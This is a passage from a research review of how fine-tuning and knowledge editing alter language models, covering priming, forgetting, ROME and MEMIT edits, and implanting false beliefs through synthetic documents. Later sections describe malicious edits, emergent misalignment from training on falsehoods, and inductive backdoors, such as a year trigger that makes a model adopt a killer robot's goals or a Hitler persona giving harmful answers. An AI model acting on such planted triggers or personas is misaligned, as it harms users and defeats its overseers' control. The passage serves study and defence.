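The table gives the fall in priming, as a median for PaLM-2 and an approximate figure for the other two models. A score of 1 means no priming, so a score of 100 that falls by 96%, to 4, still leaves the keyword four times as probable as before training. Memorisation was largely unaffected, and PaLM-2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as it did without the procedure. Discarding just 4% of the changes reduced priming only mildly.

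Sun and colleagues found this method by accident. Researchers who prune weight changes normally keep the largest ones, since these are often enough to preserve what a model has learned. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15%, the model retained both the text and the priming. Keeping the next largest 15% instead reduced priming, which led them to try discarding the largest changes.

The model could therefore reproduce the text whether it kept only the largest changes or lost the very largest. Its memory of the text must be spread redundantly over many weights, while priming depends more heavily on the weights that moved furthest. The reason for this difference is unclear, and the range of changes that can safely be discarded may be narrow. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, an earlier study from the same group, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024)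 taught a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters five false facts, one at a time. Discarding the largest 20% of the resulting changes completely erased the model's ability to predict the facts' keywords. The training differed in several ways, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but a developer would have to check that the discarded share is large enough to limit priming and small enough to preserve the fact.

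### Three presentations are not three web pages

The three-presentation result does not show that anyone can contaminate a language model by publishing the same odd paragraph three times. A text that appears once every 20 batches of eight is one in every 160 training examples, and three presentations take only 60 batches. Each time, the text is one of just eight examples that determine the adjustment. In a batch of 1,000, it would be one of a thousand. Three copies in a web-scale corpus would also be separated by far more text, and the model would usually train on much more after the last copy.

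How much a model retains from so few presentations depends on the setting. In their 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a model on a version of a false fact once every 1,200 batches, and it still predicted the keywords perfectly. But the batches held only two examples, so the fact made up half of each batch it appeared in, and the model was trained on it repeatedly in different wordings. By contrast, *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) describes adding new knowledge to models from different stages of pretraining. When models from the final stage were trained on each item only once, they ended up assigning the new knowledge a lower probability than at the start. Training on ten paraphrases of each item worked better.

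The 2024 study also tracked the model's memory of the fact for 10,000 steps after the last presentation. Much of it faded quickly, but as few as ten presentations were enough for the model to still remember some of the keywords. These tests measured memory, not priming. The two did not rise together in Llama and Gemma, so there is no reason to assume that they fade together. The poisoning experiments, which count documents in much larger corpora, address whether an attacker could do lasting damage with a small number of documents in pretraining.

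### Similar names, similar answers

PaLM-2, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b are old and mostly small by current standards, and no one appears to have repeated the Outlandish experiments on newer models. Later studies have instead looked at how new facts damage a model's existing knowledge, which is a related problem.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on a mixture of 8,000 facts already familiar to the models and 8,000 new ones. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such fall when the training data held only familiar facts.

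To find the source of the damage, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names, and two groups had names somewhere in between. The table shows results after training on 10,000 such facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and of real cities, measured before training.

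| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, the fall reached 39 points for city-like names but stayed at 4 or below for codes, although the models learned both kinds completely. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the representations of the two names overlap. This fits the Outlandish finding that priming was strongest within a theme, since two prompts about colours presumably overlap more than a prompt about a colour and one about a job. If so, the surprisingness of a text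 affects the size of the shift, while overlap affects which other prompts it reaches.

Their remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy. This cut the loss of familiar facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. Penalizing the size of the weight changes was much less effective.

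### One shared direction

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a possible reason why discarding the largest changes helps. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and found that its recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. In their account, training on the new facts first shifts all the old representations in one shared direction, towards the new answers, which leaves the old facts stored but inaccessible to the model.

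They tested this by removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix, and most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts. The procedure resembles discarding the largest 8% of changes, since both remove the most prominent part of an update, and the largest changes in the Outlandish runs may also carry a shared push. But a direction in a matrix involves many weights, large and small, so the two methods don't remove the same thing.

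The collapse sometimes went away by itself when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned cities and employers. Old facts returned as the model learned to tell the people apart. With real products, whose type was a clue to the manufacturer, the shared push remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. A single Outlandish text is probably closer to the second case, because nothing in it would lead the model to restrict "vermilion" to joy. Only the ordinary examples in the batch could do that, and few of them are likely to include questions about colours.

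### Protecting other facts

Some methods limit forgetting by treating surprising words differently during training. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) removes from the training loss tokens that the model finds hard to predict. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) does something similar with tokens where the model is very uncertain, on the grounds that these cause most of the weight changes when data are scarce. Such methods are useful for teaching a style or a task, but less so for teaching a surprising fact, because a model that is not trained on the word "vermilion" will not learn what the text claims about joy.

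Another option is to protect the facts most at risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested four newer models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 families. They built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that mention the same person, place or thing. They then trained the models on false versions of some of these facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, using 150 question-and-answer pairs for each false fact rather than a single text. Finally, they tested each model on facts up to five links away from the false ones that it had previously got right.

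Across the four models, about 36% of these answers became wrong. Errors were most common for facts whose answer appears in many other facts. Similar names explained few of the errors, but Zhang and colleagues compared only the spelling of names, not the model's internal representations, so this result does not necessarily contradict Kaplan and colleagues. Penalizing changed answers on a small set of popular facts lowered the average error rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using randomly chosen facts instead lowered it to 74.7%.

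Even the lower figure is very high, and the damage in that model was probably not just leakage between neighbouring facts. After 100 edits from a standard editing dataset, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly about entirely different people and things wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted any wrong answer, not just the newly trained one, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the damage was priming.

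## Knowledge editing and implanted beliefs

Developers have two main ways to give a model a new fact. They can calculate a change to a few weight matrices and apply it directly, or they can fine-tune the model on documents that present the fact as true. Direct editing takes about a sentence per fact, while document fine-tuning usually takes thousands of texts. With either method, the model may learn to repeat the fact but fail to draw the right conclusions from it, or may draw wrong ones.

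### Writing a fact into a layer

Most current weight editing derives from Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model normally, then with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", and then repeatedly with the same noise, each time restoring a different internal state to its normal value. If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state helps to recall the fact.

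Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks had a larger effect at that token than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6).

ROME therefore treats a weight matrix W in one middle feed-forward network as a memory. The matrix's input, called the key, represents the subject, and its output, the value, represents what the model recalls about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

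1. Compute the key k\* by averaging the matrix's input at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. For any key k, the output of the matrix changes by

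(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, gives less weight to directions that many keys share. For the Space Needle, the fraction is 1 and the output becomes v\*. For another subject, the fraction measures how much its key overlaps with k\*, so a landmark with a fraction of 0.3 gets 30% of the push towards Paris, although nobody edited it. Kaplan and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why models lose facts in fine-tuning.

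The efficacy, or reliability, of an edit is how often the model gives the new answer when asked directly. Researchers measure it alongside locality and portability.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces its successor, MEMIT, which finds the update that best fits a large batch of new facts together with the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At each layer, it divides the remaining change equally among the layers still to be edited, and it recalculates the keys before moving to the next layer.

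After 10,000 simultaneous edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time and answered unrelated questions almost as well as before (26.6% right, compared with 27.0%). After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive MEMIT edits also steadily damaged neighbouring facts, though the model withstood more edits than with ROME.

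Newer methods try to prevent this damage. AlphaEdit allows only updates that don't affect a chosen set of protected keys, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. *LOKI* (2026) builds on the same idea and scored up to 14% higher than the next best method after 1,000 edits. How well this protection works depends on which keys are chosen.

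### Harder tests for edited models

Editing methods have often scored close to 100% on efficacy, partly because the tests were lenient. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) describes how the usual test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens as it answers. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the test replaces it with "Horacio" and can still give credit for "Coppola". The test also stops the model at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow.

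Yang and colleagues took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, edited the correct answers into the model one at a time, and compared its results on the usual test with its free-form answers.

| Method | How it stores the fact | Usual test | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Restricted fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| MEND | A second network predicts the weight change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
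| ROME | Direct change to one layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Direct change to several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| GRACE | Added memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| WISE | Added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |

Average success fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. The 38.5% average understates how well ordinary weight editing worked because it includes low scores from GRACE and WISE. Models edited with those two methods often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. ROME and MEMIT still worked more than half the time, but only for single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success across methods was about 10%.

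A model that gives the new answer after an edit may have learned little more than a link between two names. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used edits such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but did the same when the sentence ended in "is not". All nine editing methods failed on negated questions across four datasets. Models edited with the negated sentence also said that her language was English. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers asked whether the new fact was true or false.

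ROME's method helps explain the failure. It writes the new value at the last token of the subject's name, and a language model reads from left to right, so the model retrieves "English" before it reaches "is not". Later computations would have to cancel it. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes another failure, in which an edited model can give the old answer again if the prompt mentions it, for example by asking whether Joe Biden is the president after an edit has replaced him with Donald Trump.

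### The editor's dilemma

An edit should also update the facts that change as a result, and no others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league changes and his country of residence probably does too, but his nationality stays the same. The model needs knowledge beyond the sentence "Messi plays for Inter Miami" to determine which facts change, and a method that only raises the probability of "Inter Miami" does not train the model to use that knowledge.

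Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) turned the dilemma into six tests in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The table applies them to an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
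| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The evaluation counted only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across the models. Aliases caused few errors, but the edited models often got logical consequences wrong, especially for well-known subjects. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

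When a ROME edit failed one of these tests, the model kept its old answer only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. The tests used GPT-2, GPT-J and other models of that period, and larger models generally did better.

The problem persists with newer methods. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J and found that, on average, the models made 62.5% of the wanted changes but lost 64.7% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit lost the most nearby facts, 71.2%, although it is designed to protect other knowledge. Its protected keys may represent general knowledge well but miss the facts closest to an edit. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, making 68.2% of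 the wanted changes and losing 54.5% of the nearby facts.

These losses are consistent with the good locality scores that Yang and colleagues reported for single edits, because those scores came from questions about unrelated matters, such as when London's clock tower was built. An edit about a footballer can change the model's answer about the footballer's nationality without changing its answer about the clock tower.

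In the GPT-J tests, the closer a fact's key was to the edited one, the more likely the model was to lose that fact. For facts that should change, some closeness helped, but too much could hurt. If two facts have nearly the same key but need different new answers, it is hard for one matrix to supply both. The researchers' method calculates the answers for a whole neighbourhood of facts at once and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved both sides of the trade-off by at least 7%, but it needs a list of which facts should change and which should stay. The list comes partly from logical rules, so the results depend on whether those rules reflect the edit's real consequences.

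An edit can also damage facts that are far from the edited subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly a model represented two facts, then edited one and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. The rank correlations between these two measurements were between 0.70 and 0.92 for three models and five editing methods. The researchers had chosen pairs of facts with a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation, but the result fits the overlap formula for ROME. Editing a political fact can therefore affect a fact about music if the model represents the two facts similarly.

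Standard tests can miss such changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model after ROME edits that involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR on unrelated prompts, and often described entertainers as political figures. Its scores on a standard set of yes-or-no personality questions barely changed.

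### Java in the Paris office

The same dilemma can arise in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on staff records so that employees can ask about their colleagues. The Paris and Berlin offices each have 20 people, but only four records from each office list a programming language, which is Java for all four in Paris and Python for all four in Berlin. The firm then adds the record "Inès works in the Paris office" for a new employee. When asked which language Inès uses, the model answers "Java".

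Nothing in the records supports this, and Inès may not be a programmer. The model may also conclude that Inès works in France, which is true. A user who sees only the two answers cannot tell which one is unfounded. This example is invented, but it has the same structure as the tests by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, where four people per pair were enough for some models to extend an association to other people.

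Direct questions and paraphrases about Inès's office would not reveal the error, and neither would unrelated questions about London. The firm needs more specific checks:

- **Search the records.** If the model names a language for someone, a record should say so. For Inès, the right answer is that her language is not recorded.
- **Question the gaps.** The firm can ask about all 32 existing employees with no recorded language. If the model gives Java for Paris and Python for Berlin, it has learned a rule about offices.
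- **Move someone.** If a Python programmer transfers from Berlin to Paris, the person's language should not change. This adapts the relation specificity test of Cohen and colleagues.
- **Break the pattern.** The firm can shuffle the eight recorded languages between the offices and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model. If the answer about Inès changes accordingly, it came from the pattern in the records.

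Comparing a new employee in each office also helps, because priming could have made the word "Java" more probable everywhere. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | "Java" for a new Paris employee | "Java" for a new Berlin employee |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 20% |
| After, if the model linked Java to Paris | 80% | 3% |
| After, if priming raised "Java" everywhere | 45% | 45% |

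The firm could also keep the records in a database and put the relevant one in the prompt. The model might still guess a language, but anyone who checked the record would see that it does not mention one.

### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning supplies much more context than a single record. Slocum and colleagues give a language model their description of the invented world. The model lists kinds of documents that might exist there, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes, writes and revises specific documents. The researchers then use these documents and ordinary web pages to fine-tune the model they want to change, using a low-rank adapter. Without the web pages and a short label at the start of each synthetic document, the fine-tuned model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

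They tested this method on 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried AlphaEdit and a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt was the most effective of 20 that another model had written to make each claim convincing.

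The researchers wanted to know how deeply a model believed a claim, meaning how far it treated the claim like a fact from pretraining. They measured this in three ways:

- **Generalisation.** The model has to use the claim in a related task or work out its consequences. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, or had another model argue against it over four turns.
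- **Internal representation.** A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for known true and false statements, indicates whether the implanted claim resembles the true ones.

| Measure | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Good for most claims | Poor | Good for most claims |
| Resistance to challenge | Poor | Poor | Good for most claims |
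| Resembles true statements on a standard probe | For most claims | Poor | For most claims |

Synthetic documents did best overall, and longer reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs. In a separate test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned critically about some of the claims for up to about 1,200 tokens, with no consistent effect. Results were weakest for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

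In a stricter internal test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims the probes identified, because the probes may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

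These comparisons show which complete procedure worked best, but the procedures used very different amounts of data. AlphaEdit received the description of the invented world as a list of single-sentence facts, while the fine-tuned model trained on 40,000 documents.

### How many documents an implanted belief needs

The standard recipe uses about 20 million tokens of synthetic text for one claim, which cost about $80 to generate with the model used for most of the experiments. When Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000, it was strong for the more plausible claims. For claims that contradicted basic knowledge, belief continued to increase with more documents.

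With the total amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims as using many different ones. For one implausible claim, however, belief, as measured by open-ended answers, fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts generated them. Models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim to draw other conclusions, but variety made little difference to their answers to direct questions about it. The documents worked best when they stated the claim clearly and did not contradict one another. Looking realistic or coming from credible sources mattered much less.

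*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a smaller replication, trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each of three implausible claims. It used probes to measure belief in each claim and in 20 of its likely consequences. Belief in the claim always rose, but belief in the consequences sometimes did not. For false baking advice, the probability assigned to the claim rose by 0.53 in the smaller model, and the probability assigned to its consequences rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the probability rose by 0.38 for the claim and fell by 0.02 for the consequences. Probabilities for unrelated statements also changed in the smaller model but stayed mostly the same in the larger one.

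The training also made ordinary true and false statements harder to separate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap in probability between them fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or general conversation had no such effect, but training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. The post concludes that false facts in particular make a model worse at telling true from false, but much of the change may come from training on an unfamiliar type of text.

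These numbers are much larger than the four people in the staff records, but the tasks also differ. These documents have to overturn something the model already knows and, ideally, change its answers in many kinds of task. Inès's language conflicts with nothing the model already knew, and the wrong answer only has to complete a familiar kind of sentence. A few examples can be enough to create a spurious association, but in these tests it took thousands of documents to implant a belief that the model kept when someone argued against it.

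### Repeating a claim without believing it

An edited model that still represents the old fact as true may have problems besides inconsistency. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to deny what it represents as true can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, a form of emergent misalignment. Their main experiments used the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

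In the first experiment, the model was trained on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, at five levels of wrongness. When the errors were in arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst. The less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. But the answers the original model disbelieved most were also the most absurd, so the trained model may simply have learned to give bad answers.

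A second experiment, which changed one fact per model, came closer to knowledge editing. The researchers chose 12 facts from current events that the model clearly represented as true, and prepared two sets of false training data for each. In the instructed version, they told the model writing the training answers to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. In the immersive version, they described to that model a coherent world in which the outcome had happened, and told it that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, leaving only the questions and answers.

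After training, all the models asserted the false fact, but a truth probe showed that some still ranked the true one higher. Among models trained on the instructed data, those that kept a stronger belief in the true fact tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions after excluding an outlier fact about Pluto. The immersive data caused less misalignment than the instructed data for 11 of the 12 facts.

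Surviving belief cannot be the whole explanation, because the immersive data still caused less misalignment at the same level of belief. The two datasets also differed enough in wording that a simple classifier could tell them apart by vocabulary. Answers from a model instructed to say something false might carry traces of dishonesty that the trained model picks up, whatever it believes. Testing this would require changing the belief without changing the style of the answers.

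The false-fact data are hard to screen out because they look harmless. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits, responded to the falsehoods but did not show which version of the data would cause more misalignment.

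A developer who updates a fact should therefore test both whether the model gives the new answer and whether it still represents the old fact as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only low-rank fine-tuning on questions and answers, so the result may not apply to ROME or to synthetic documents. Synthetic documents resemble the immersive version, so they might be safer in this respect, but this is untested.

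### False facts marked in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. Researchers could use such a model to test how an AI behaves when it believes a false description of its situation. The model has to learn in training how to treat the marked field, but it reads the claim itself in the prompt, so this is not out-of-context reasoning.

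The training data covered up to about 10,000 false facts, with around 200 to 500 documents for each. Each document followed a statement of the fact in the marked field and assumed that the fact was true. The model learned to predict only the document. The researchers added true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant field.

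The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model then received prompts containing false facts that it had never trained on. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in its answer or its written reasoning.

| Facts in training | Belief in new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

The original model often went along with a marked fact but nearly always said where the fact came from, so its low score doesn't mean it ignored the prompt. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for false facts from two public datasets.

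After this training, adding a new claim takes only a sentence in the prompt. But the model must first be trained on roughly 20,000 to 50,000 documents, even in the version with 100 facts.

On questions about consequences and estimates, the model often came close to a separate model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about the same claim. It did worse on events after its original training data ended, and it backed down much more easily when a user challenged it. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. This raised belief scores further, but the improvement is harder to interpret because the training rewarded almost exactly what the scores measure.

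To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a tool that translates activations into the words associated with them. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared no more often for marked false facts than for true ones. The model also remained better at telling real things from invented ones than the models fine-tuned on a single claim. But in early trials the method did not help with safety audits, partly because small models often already acted as if they believed the ordinary prompts used in them.

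### Malicious edits

The same techniques can insert false or harmful claims. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of knowledge editing, cites experiments in which injecting a single biased sentence increased bias in a model's general output. It also cites experiments in which an edited model passed false claims to unedited models, and succeeded more often in longer conversations.

General tests are unlikely to catch this. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that two Llama chat models scored almost the same on two tests of general knowledge and two of reasoning after five successive edits with false facts, biased statements or unsafe content. Scores fluctuated somewhat more when the edits changed the model's weights directly than when the material was placed in the prompt.

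Someone with access to the weights may also be able to detect a ROME edit by inspecting them. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a single layer, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this leaves a pattern that can reveal which layer was edited and what kind of fact was changed. A user who can only send prompts can't see this pattern, and would have to ask about the affected subject to notice anything wrong.

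## Small fine-tuning sets that change behaviour broadly

Implanting a lasting false belief took thousands of documents, but fine-tuning a model on a few hundred one-line answers can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects, as in a well-known example where the answers were the names of birds.

### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives an archaic name from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1827–1838). After three passes through the data, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

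As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the model on modern bird names, and it did not respond as if it were in the nineteenth century. The shift therefore came from the age of the names, not from training on a narrow list of birds. Priming cannot explain it either, since the model mentioned the telegraph, which was not in the list of birds. The model had to connect the names with a period and fill in other details of that period from pretraining. Since the old names appear mostly in old books, it had probably learned that connection before fine-tuning.

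### Ninety answers from one biography

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 90 questions and answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for the music of Wagner. Each answer is harmless on its own and true of many other people. After training, the model took on a Hitler persona and gave harmful or malicious answers on other subjects too.

This also worked when ordinary examples made up 97% of the data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes that version and reports training new models on it. All 90 biographical questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. The other 3,000 examples are general instructions and school mathematics problems, with answers the model wrote itself. A model trained on this mixture normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well, but answers in character when a prompt asks for the unusual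 format.

The effect appeared in a minority of answers. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the models their name in the unusual format, 31% of the answers included "Hitler". On a standard set of open-ended questions in that format, 11% of answers were misaligned. Training went through the 90 documents seven times, which makes 630 presentations, almost the same number as for the birds.

In this experiment, the training data included the trigger alongside the biographical answers. The model inferred only whose answers they were and how such a person would respond to other prompts.

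### Backdoors that no example contains

Betley, Cocola and colleagues also created what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, the robot that protects people in *Terminator 2*. In the first film, set in 1984, the same kind of robot is a killer. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the fine-tuned model adopted the killer's goals. Only its knowledge of the films could have linked the year to those goals.

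The other test used US presidents. Each training prompt contained a random-looking number in which some digits gave a president's place in the order of presidents, and the model learned to answer as that president. The researchers left certain presidents out of the training data. When given a number for one of these presidents, some of the trained models still answered as him, so they had learned the code and applied it to a new case.

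Other models trained on the same data did not infer the backdoor, even though the runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can infer a backdoor of this kind, but not that it reliably will. Anyone who tests a single model and finds nothing has learned little about the data, because another run might turn out differently.

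### Why the broad persona might win

Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. Here the hypotheses are characters that the model could be playing, and the evidence is the training data.

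As an invented example, suppose there are three candidates: a modern assistant, a nineteenth-century character, and an otherwise modern character who uses nineteenth-century names for birds. The nineteenth-century character has a prior of one in a million. The birds-only character is a stranger combination, so its prior is one in a hundred million. The modern assistant gives an archaic bird name once in 1,000 answers, and each of the others does so half the time.

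| Archaic names seen | Modern assistant | Nineteenth century throughout | Nineteenth century for birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Three or four examples are enough to rule out the modern assistant persona. A persona that is Victorian about everything and one that is Victorian only about birds predict the bird names equally well, so more names don't change their relative probability. The general persona was 100 times as probable before training and remains so, which is why the model becomes Victorian about everything.

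Adding modern answers on other subjects would reduce the nineteenth-century character's lead over the birds-only one. If the nineteenth-century character is half as likely to give each of these answers, each one halves its lead, and seven are enough to put it behind. Many real examples would reduce the lead by less, since a Victorian can solve a school mathematics problem too. This fits the diluted biography experiment, in which 3,000 ordinary answers kept the persona from appearing without its formatting cue.

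Nadaf gives a similar account of misaligned models, in which competent but harmful answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them. The persona subspace Nadaf found in a model before fine-tuning could be where the model stores its estimate of that author.

The Bayesian explanation has some problems. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whenever the prior and the evidence are the same, so it does not explain why some seeds failed in the president experiment. The prior may also be unstable. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of a model, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect reversed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. If a preference for simple characters explained these results, it would have to appear and disappear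 just as often.

The larger problem is that "simpler" can fit any result if researchers decide only afterwards which persona was the simple one. To test the account, they would first have to measure the model's preference between the personas, perhaps by how readily the original model plays each one when prompted. They could then predict how many modern answers the training set would need for the model to give old-fashioned answers only about birds, and train models with more and fewer than that. If the number needed did not depend on the measured preference, that would be evidence against the explanation.

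### Emergent misalignment

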